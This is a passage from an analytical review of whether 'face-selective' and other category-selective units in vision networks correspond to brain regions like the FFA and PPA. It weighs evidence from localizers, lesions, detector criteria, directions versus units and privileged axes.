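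The result for animal faces does not necessarily contradict Janini and Cichy, whose face units passed a test with animal faces, because the tests were different. Suppose the FFA responds at 1.0 to human faces, 0.9 to animal faces and 0.3 to objects, and a group of units responds at 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3. The units would pass a test of whether animal faces produce a stronger response than objects, but fail a test of whether the drop from human to animal faces is as small as it is in the FFA.

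### Predicting voxels without the selective units

Dipani and Ratan Murty also tested how much the selective units contribute to encoding models. They predicted voxel responses in the FFA, PPA and body area from all the units in a layer, from all except the selective ones, and from the selective ones alone. Removing the selective units hardly affected the predictions, but using only those units made them substantially worse. The researchers conclude that the selective units are neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting responses in these regions. They found the same when they constrained the models' weights to be sparse and positive.

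This result is consistent with Prince and colleagues' finding that matched units predict a region better than units with other preferences do, because that study compared groups of selective units, while this comparison includes the rest of the layer. But it weakens the suggestion that the selective units are the network's special counterpart to the FFA, since the other units contain enough information to replace them.

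Some of those other units may be tuned similarly to the ones removed. With a threshold of 7, a unit with a t of 6 against every category stays in the layer, although its tuning is probably similar to that of a unit with a t of 8. The researchers repeated the experiment with thresholds down to 3, which would remove most such units. Lower thresholds would not remove the mixed-selective units that van Dyck and Dobs described, which fail the comparison with bodies at any threshold. Removing them along with the face-selective units would be a stricter test of necessity.

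The finding about sufficiency depends on the pictures used. Much of the variation among the 515 everyday photographs is between categories such as animals, food and streets, and units chosen for their response to faces may carry little information about those differences. A small group of units also gives the encoding model fewer predictors than a full layer does. Comparing the selective units with random groups of the same size would show how much of the drop in prediction accuracy is due to the number of units.

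### A body cluster that did not match

AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the clusters on the Topo-Omni model's two-dimensional sheet with data from up to six people, using profiles that covered ten conditions, five visual and five auditory. The face cluster correlated with the FFA at 0.88 and the scene cluster with the PPA at 0.63. The scene correlation was not significant (p = 0.077), and the face correlation was not significant when the researchers used rank correlation instead.

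The body cluster was the clearest failure to match the brain. Its 309 units formed a coherent patch and responded more to bodies than to objects, but their response profile correlated with that of the human body area at only 0.38 (p = 0.29). The units responded almost as strongly to faces as to bodies. The localizer contrast could not reveal this because it compared bodies only with objects.

This cluster passes a localizer without reproducing the response profile of the brain region it is named after, but ten conditions are too few to establish how large the mismatch is. Using the Fisher transformation, the 95% confidence interval for its correlation of 0.38 runs from about −0.33 to 0.81, so a strong resemblance remains possible. This overlaps with the interval for the face cluster's correlation of 0.88, which runs from about 0.56 to 0.97.

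Results for the same model depend on the method of comparison. When AlKhamissi and colleagues used an encoding model with ordinary linear weights and a larger group of body-selective units, they predicted the human body area's responses to photographs with a noise-corrected correlation of 0.74, as high as their score for FFA-1. The pictures and units differed between the two analyses, but the encoding model alone would have given no sign of a problem.

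A version of the model trained without the spatial objective matched human profiles about equally well, with an average rank correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.51 for the version trained with it. Arranging similar units next to one another made the model's layout more like the brain's but did not make its responses more like the brain's.

### Why the two 2026 studies disagree

Janini and Cichy conclude that self-supervised networks largely reproduce the tuning of the FFA and PPA. Dipani and Ratan Murty conclude that selectivity in networks is a different thing from selectivity in the brain. The two studies' numbers for faces are closer than these conclusions suggest. Subtracting the best network's gap from the human standard puts both studies' scores on roughly the same scale.

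| Study | What it compared | Fitted weights | Faces | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prince and colleagues | 515 single photographs | Yes | 0.58 (roughly 0.69 corrected) | 0.69 (roughly 0.82 corrected) |
| Janini and Cichy | Averages for 40 conditions | No | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Dipani and Ratan Murty, best network | 515 single photographs | No | About 0.66 | About 0.70 |

For faces, much of the disagreement is about what counts as a good score. Janini and Cichy describe 0.73 as a substantial correspondence, but a perfect model could have reached 0.99 on their brain data, so their networks fell short by about 0.26. Dipani and Ratan Murty treat a shortfall of 0.32 as evidence of a fundamental difference. Readers could fairly describe both results as a moderate resemblance, well short of what a perfect model would score.

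For scenes, the gap between 0.93 and 0.70 is too large to come from a difference in description, and averaging is the most likely explanation. Suppose the response to a picture, in both the PPA and a group of scene units, is the sum of two parts. One depends on the kind of picture and is identical in both systems, and the other depends on the individual picture and is unrelated between them. If the two parts vary equally, the correlation across single pictures is 0.5. Averaging over 100 pictures of each kind reduces the variance of the individual part to a hundredth, so the correlation between the averages rises to 0.99. Two studies could therefore report very different correlations for the same units.

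The pictures could have a similar effect, because Janini and Cichy's conditions range from isolated objects on gray to full views of rooms and landscapes. A wide range makes a high correlation easier to get. Most everyday photographs show some kind of setting, so they differ more subtly.

The studies also used different networks and ways of choosing units. Janini and Cichy tested one design and chose units with varied color pictures, while Dipani and Ratan Murty tested many designs and used fLoc with a much stricter threshold. Units chosen with the color pictures may be more like the brain, but this probably isn't the main reason for the disagreement. A gap remained when Dipani and Ratan Murty changed the localizer and the threshold, and even when they matched units directly to voxels.

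Researchers could settle much of this without new scans, because both sets of brain recordings are public. They could run the 515 photographs through Janini and Cichy's eight networks and the images from the 40 conditions through Dipani and Ratan Murty's 35 networks, keeping the units each study selected. They could also calculate how closely people's brain responses agree within each dataset. If the eight networks also scored about 0.7 for the PPA on single photographs, the networks and selection rules would not explain the difference between the studies. Researchers could then test the effect of averaging by grouping the photographs by content and averaging within each group. If averaging explains the difference, the scores should rise as the groups get larger.

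The most revealing comparison would separate differences between categories from differences within them. Janini and Cichy took a step toward this by removing the preferred category. The complementary test is to keep only the preferred category and check whether the faces that most activate the FFA also most activate the face units. A simple face detector could match the FFA's responses well across all 515 photographs, but not across a set in which every picture contains a face.

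## What a selective unit shows about a concept

Calling a unit a "face unit" can mean four different things. The unit may prefer faces to the other categories in the localizer. It may detect faces, firing when an image contains one and not otherwise. The network may use it to process faces. Or the network may have a concept of a face, which the unit somehow embodies. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

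| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The unit prefers faces among the categories shown | Higher responses to faces than to each other category, on held-out images |
| The unit detects faces | Few misses and few false alarms across a wide range of images, with faces about as common as in ordinary use |
| The network uses the unit to process faces | Worse performance on face tasks when the unit or its group is off, compared with other tasks and with equally active groups |
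| The network has a concept of a face | Consistent treatment of faces in photographs, drawings, profiles and partial views, as distinct from look-alikes, in more than one task |

A localizer result is evidence only that a unit responds more strongly to one category, such as faces, than to others. Lesions provide evidence about whether the network uses the unit. Having a concept of a face is a property of the whole network, so no measurement of a single unit can establish it. A network could even have the concept without any face-selective units.

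### Preferring faces and detecting them

A unit that only just passes the threshold that Dipani and Ratan Murty used has a t of 7 and therefore a d of 0.58. If its responses to faces and to other images follow bell curves of equal width, its response is above the midpoint between the two means for 61% of faces and 39% of other images.

In a collection of 1,000 photographs with 100 faces, the unit would fire for about 61 of the faces and 347 of the other pictures. Only 15% of its firings would be for faces, compared with 10% for a unit that fired at random. Raising the cut-off so that only 1% of the other images exceed it would increase that share to 31%, but the unit would then miss 96% of the faces.

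Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied this kind of reasoning to units that other researchers had called detectors. The term had become popular after Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, reported that networks trained only to classify scenes developed detectors for the objects in those scenes. Zhou and colleagues used a precision criterion, calling a unit a detector if more than 75% of the 60 images that activated it most showed the same thing.

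Gale and colleagues ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They measured more than 5,000 units and filters in its last three hidden layers. One unit in the first fully connected layer had a precision of 0.98 for Monarch butterflies, meaning that 59 of the 60 images that activated it most were Monarchs. Those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the set, and another 72 produced no response.

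A selectivity index built like the face selectivity index was just as misleading. In the second fully connected layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested scored above 0.9 for some class, meaning their average response to that class was more than 19 times their average response to everything else. Yet even the network's best unit by a stricter measure responded more strongly to at least one non-Monarch image than to 92% of the Monarch images.

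Gale and colleagues also looked for the cut-off that gave each unit the highest "informedness", which is the share of the class's images above the cut-off minus the share of other images above it. The best unit, again for Monarchs, scored 0.91. They report that even for this unit, over 99% of the images above the cut-off were not Monarchs, but their counts imply a slightly lower figure. With an informedness of 0.91, at most 9% of the other images, or about 65,000, can be above the cut-off, so at most 98% of the images above it can be non-Monarchs.

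Most of those false alarms occur because Monarchs are rare, making up about one in 580 of the images. Under the bell-curve assumption, an informedness of 0.91 corresponds to a d of about 3.4, far larger than that of a typical face-selective unit. If one image in ten were a Monarch, about 70% of the same unit's firings would be correct. So whether a unit counts as a "detector" also depends on the cut-off and the mix of images, and Gale and colleagues' harshest figure depends as much on ImageNet's 1,000 classes as on AlexNet.

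They accept that how selective a unit must be to count as a detector is partly a matter of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable is that, at some cut-off, the unit should have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. If one image in ten is a face, a unit needs a d of about 1.6 to meet that standard, which corresponds to a t of about 19 with fLoc's 288 pictures per category. The face-selective units that Prince and colleagues found had an average t of 9.29. Some of those units may have met the standard, but the average one probably didn't.

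Another way to name a unit is to generate images that activate it strongly and ask people what they see. Gale and colleagues did this too, and the results often disagreed with the other measures. For one filter in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, people saw dogs in the generated images, and the photograph that activated it most showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest selectivity index was "monitor".

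### What a face-selective unit is tuned to

Gale and colleagues suggest that their butterfly unit responds to some unidentified feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other things. A face-selective unit could likewise be responding to a feature that is more common in faces, such as dark patches above a lighter one. Such a unit would prefer faces in most image sets, and its responses to images without faces would show which feature it responds to.

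Neuroscientists have found this pattern in monkeys. In *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific* (2023), Vinken, Prince and colleagues recorded from neurons in and around the face patches of macaques, which are clusters of cells that respond more to faces than to objects. They showed the animals faces and hundreds of objects. The cells' responses to the objects were graded and predicted how face-selective each cell was, which would be unexpected if the cells were tuned only to faces. Color and simple shape properties couldn't account for this relationship. The responses to objects also gave information about the cells' tuning that responses to faces did not.

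Prince and colleagues add that networks trained on ImageNet predicted these cells' responses better than networks trained only on faces. A cell can therefore respond most strongly to faces while being tuned to features that many objects share to some degree.

In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) found that this is true of only part of a face cell's response. They showed macaques 1,525 faces and 1,392 objects and described each picture with 60 numbers computed from AlexNet's first fully connected layer. For each cell, they found the combination of these numbers that best predicted its responses to objects, and separately the combination that best predicted its responses to faces. They call each combination an axis.

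The two axes were similar from about 50 to 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, as expected if the cells applied the same tuning to everything. Then the face axis changed abruptly. In one face patch, 62% of cells reversed their tuning along the two main dimensions, and new tuning appeared for features that distinguish one face from another. Objects did not cause this switch. Shi and colleagues interpret it as a change from detecting a face to working out whose face it is.

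Units in an ordinary feedforward network have no second stage of this kind. AlexNet computes each unit's response once, with the same weights for every image, and Shi and colleagues found that the face and object axes of its units were correlated. A unit's response therefore resembles, at most, the early part of a face cell's response. The weights that make it prefer faces also determine how it responds to clocks and shoes. Showing it several hundred different objects is therefore a good way to find out what it is tuned to, by seeing which ones activate it most.

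Even the early responses of face cells don't reliably show that a face is present. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* examined responses to objects that look like faces. The cells responded mostly to features in the parts of the picture that served as eyes, such as an egg yolk, which doesn't look like an eye on its own. The study concludes that relatively simple properties such as contrast and shape largely drive these cells.

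*The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* found that the responses of face-selective neurons in two macaques depended on much more than local features. When the monkeys viewed complex natural images, these neurons responded to the part of a picture where a face ought to be, such as above a body, even if something else was there. An isolated cut-out of a face can't reveal either property.

Responses to unusual faces are hard to interpret as evidence for a concept. In their tests with illusory faces, Janini and Cichy included objects of the same kinds without the illusion, which helps rule out a preference for those kinds of object. Such tests can show that a response doesn't depend on skin texture. But a person who sees a face in an electrical socket also knows that the socket has no face. For a unit that supposedly detects faces, a strong response to the socket is a false alarm. Evidence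 for a concept would have to include some sign that the network treats real and illusory faces differently when the difference matters. The networks' poor results with cartoon faces are a more direct problem for the claim that they have a concept of faces.

### Information in units that fail the test

Units without a preference for faces can still carry information about them. In 2001, James Haxby and colleagues scanned people who were looking at faces, cats, several kinds of man-made object and nonsense pictures. The researchers could identify which category a person was viewing from the pattern of activity across the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, even when they left out the areas that responded most to that category.

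Prince and colleagues describe such findings as the strongest evidence for a distributed code, in which a whole population of neurons represents each category and low responses are as informative as high ones, like the zeros and ones in a binary code. They note that researchers still debate whether the brain uses all this information to recognize things.

A small example shows how two units can fail a localizer and still identify faces perfectly. Let both units respond to an image's contrast, which varies across images with a standard deviation of 1. Unit A's output is the contrast plus 0.1 if the image contains a face. Unit B's output is just the contrast. With fLoc, unit A would have a t of about 1.2, and unit B would have no preference at all. But a unit in the next layer could compute

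r = max(0, 10A − 10B),

which is 1 for every face and 0 for everything else. Switching off unit B would ruin this perfect face detector, although B carries no information about faces by itself. Its job is to cancel out the contrast.

The example shows that the selective units in a layer may not include every unit that face recognition depends on. A localizer would still find the unit in the next layer, so localizers aren't useless.

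### Concepts as directions

Many researchers look for concepts in directions instead of units. If a layer has 100 units, its response to an image is a list of 100 numbers, or a point in a 100-dimensional space with one axis per unit. A direction in that space can run along one axis or mix all of them, and the next layer can read out a mixture as easily as a single unit.

Suppose faces differ from other images by a shift of five standard deviations along a direction that draws equally on all 100 units, and that the units otherwise vary independently. A cut-off along that direction would classify over 99% of images correctly. Each unit receives only a small part of the shift:

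d = 5 / √100 = 0.5.

With 288 pictures per category, that gives an average t of 6. Most of the units would fail a threshold of 7, and the rest would pass because of which pictures happened to be used. The label "face-selective unit" would be nearly arbitrary in this network, although the layer as a whole separates faces almost perfectly.

A unit can also help represent several concepts. Interpretability researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things, and neuroscientists call a similar property of neurons mixed selectivity. A common explanation is superposition. A layer with 100 units can have at most 100 directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent more than 100 features if their directions overlap slightly. Each unit then contributes to many features. fLoc includes images of cars but not waterfalls, so it could reveal that a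 face-selective unit also responds to cars but would miss a response to waterfalls.

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) tested whether two functions can be separate in a network even though no unit specializes in either. They trained recurrent networks, which process inputs over time, on 11 tasks from cognitive science. They tried to separate pairs of tasks in several ways, including assigning whole units to each task and rotating the space to find a separate set of directions for each. They checked a separation by switching off one part and measuring how much worse the network did on each task.

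The answer depended on the networks' nonlinearity, the function applied to each unit's weighted sum. Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. For one pair of unrelated tasks, assigning units by how much they varied in each task gave these networks a score of 0.59 on an index of double dissociation, and rotating raised it to 0.73. Other networks used tanh, which limits outputs to between −1 and 1 and treats positive and negative sums alike. For the same tasks, assigning units gave 0.00 and rotating gave 0.37. Someone looking only at units would have concluded that the tanh networks had no separate parts for the two tasks.

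Saha and colleagues report similar results for vision models, where they separated a picture's content from its artistic style. They checked whether an image's nearest neighbors in the "content" part showed the same scene, and whether those in the "style" part had the same style. This evidence is less direct because it shows that the information is separable, but not that the network uses the two parts separately.

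### Why units may still matter

If directions can do everything that units can, a unit might be no more meaningful than any other direction, and in a purely linear network this would be true. One could rotate a layer's outputs, so that each new unit was a blend of the old ones, and adjust the next layer's weights to undo the rotation. The network would produce the same outputs, but a localizer would find different selective units, or none.

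ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each unit separately. If two units have sums of 1 and −1, ReLU turns them into 1 and 0. If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, the sums become about 1.41 and 0, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives 1 and −1. The two networks therefore compute different things, so training can favor some axes over others.

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for preferred axes in networks and brains. They matched each unit in one system with the unit in another that responded most similarly, and measured how well the pairs agreed on new stimuli. They then rotated one system's axes at random and repeated the test. Rotation preserves every distance between responses, so if only these distances mattered, the agreement would stay the same. They found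 that axes were consistent between individual brains, between networks with different designs and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input, such as images.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) calls this kind of match strong alignment, in which each unit in one network corresponds to a unit in another, apart from scale. In weak alignment, only the layers as a whole correspond, and matching them may require mixing their units. Strong alignment is evidence that training on similar tasks leads networks to similar units, but it doesn't show what those units mean. For example, a texture detector could recur in every network and be unrelated to any concept that people would recognize.

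In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether the preferred axes help a network do its task. They trained 180 small image classifiers, rewarding some for matching the axes of a reference network and others for avoiding them. In every layer they tested, the networks that matched were more accurate. However, their alignment measure covers both individual units and the population as a whole. Pushing a network away from a good reference may therefore have damaged its geometry as well as its axes, which would lower accuracy even if the axes didn't matter. A fairer comparison would keep the geometry similar and vary only the axes.

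### What counts as a unit in a transformer

In AlexNet, the outputs after ReLU are the obvious choice of unit. Many of the networks that Dipani and Ratan Murty tested are vision transformers, which offer at least three choices. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) faced this choice in *IRIS* when they looked for units tuned to line orientation.

A transformer has a list of numbers for each image patch, called the residual stream, which every block reads from and adds to. A researcher can treat each number as a unit. But no nonlinearity acts on these numbers one at a time, and Mohan and colleagues point out that the residual stream can in principle be rotated without changing what the network does.

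Each block also contains a small network called an MLP, whose hidden neurons each pass through a nonlinearity separately. These neurons are the closest equivalent of AlexNet's units. The third option is to train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite the activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Mohan and colleagues relied mainly on these features because they are the most likely to each represent one thing. But a face-selective feature of this kind is a direction found by the autoencoder, and another autoencoder might divide the same activity differently.

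The number of units also depends on whether a study counts each position separately. A model that divides an image into 14 × 14 patches and keeps 768 numbers for each has 150,528 numbers in its residual stream after every block, or 768 if a researcher averages over patches. Readers can learn little from a percentage of "face-selective units" unless they know which total it is based on.

The most detailed evidence on whether a transformer's own axes matter comes from language models. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) applied the rotation test to the residual streams of 12 language models, three of which were not transformers but had a similar stream. Units in one model matched units in another with an average correlation of 0.27, which fell to 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is tiny, but it appeared in all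 12 comparisons, and comparing the models with brain recordings and with features such as grammatical correctness showed similar differences.

De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gave the best match, and it did far better than the models' own axes on most of these comparisons. They therefore call the axes "partially canonical". They report that in convolutional vision networks, the axes come much closer to the best possible match. So the case for studying units is stronger for AlexNet than for a transformer's residual stream.

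Some researchers are more optimistic about MLP neurons in language models. De Varda and colleagues report that Cammarata argued in 2026 for studying neurons and circuits directly because they are already "clean" and interpretable. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one computation. De Varda and colleagues also cite work that found that circuits traced through MLP neurons are as sparse as circuits built from sparse-autoencoder features.

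The finding about circuits weakens the argument that units are hopelessly mixed, but it doesn't automatically apply to vision networks. It also doesn't show that any particular label is correct. Even if a neuron has a single function, a five-category localizer may mislabel it because the category it responds to isn't among the five. As de Varda and colleagues stress, an axis can also be privileged without representing a single concept.

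### The contrastive-coding argument

Prince and colleagues make the best case for taking selective units seriously. They call their account contrastive coding. Under self-supervised training, the network must represent each image differently from the others. Photographs with similar content still tend to get similar representations, and faces look enough alike, and different enough from everything else, to form a cluster. As the layers separate these clusters, some units come to respond strongly to one cluster and weakly to the rest.

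ReLU removes negative values, so a layer passes information on only through units with positive outputs. Prince and colleagues argue that strongly active units therefore route an image's content to similarly tuned units in the next layer. The images that most strongly activate a unit would then show what it does in the network. In a purely geometric account, by contrast, any rotation of the units would work equally well.

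The account is also a compromise between specialized modules and distributed codes. The features develop together and none is dedicated to a particular category, which explains why information about faces is available almost everywhere. But the final classifier can recognize a class from a few units, so the network doesn't have to use all the information that a researcher can extract. This fits well with the separate deficits in the lesion experiments.

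Saha and colleagues' recurrent networks provide some independent support for the idea that one-sided outputs make individual units important. Functions aligned with individual units in the networks with a ReLU-like nonlinearity, but not in those with tanh, which lets negative outputs through as easily as positive ones.

Some of Prince and colleagues' evidence is weaker than it looks. In one figure, they plot each layer's images as points on a plane and show that the arrows for face-selective units point toward the faces. The localizer almost guarantees this, because they used it to select units that respond more to faces. The readout is also sparse partly because they penalized large weights. Its high accuracy shows that a few units per class are enough, but not that a network would rely on so few without the penalty. However, they report that the lesion results also hold with an ordinary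 readout.

A more basic difficulty is that silence can carry information even in a ReLU network. Suppose a unit in the next layer computes

r = max(0, 3 − s),

where s is the output of a scene-selective unit. It responds at 3 when the scene unit is silent and at 0 when the scene unit's output is 3 or more. The scene unit sends nothing forward when it is off, but the constant in the next unit does the rest. Switching off the scene unit permanently would make the second unit respond to every image, scenes included. Positive activity is the only thing a ReLU layer transmits, yet the next layer can still make use of its absence.

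The argument also doesn't establish what information the active units pass on. A unit with a d of 0.58 for faces is active for many other images, and it passes on information about those too. Contrastive coding is consistent with the finding that lesioning face units impairs recognition of dog breeds, because it does not depend on the units standing for faces. It supports the idea that selective units have a job in the network and that their strongest responses are a good guide to that job, but it gives no particular reason to think that the job matches the English word "face".

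Researchers could test how much of a network's face processing the selective units account for by comparing two interventions. They would first find the direction in a layer that best separates faces from a wide range of other images, remove only the activity along it, and measure the effect on several face tasks. They would then restore that activity, switch off the selective units instead, and repeat the measurements. Both interventions should disturb the layer by a similar amount. If the routing argument is right, they should impair performance similarly. If removing the direction impairs it much more, the localizer has found only a few of the units that contribute to a widely shared representation.
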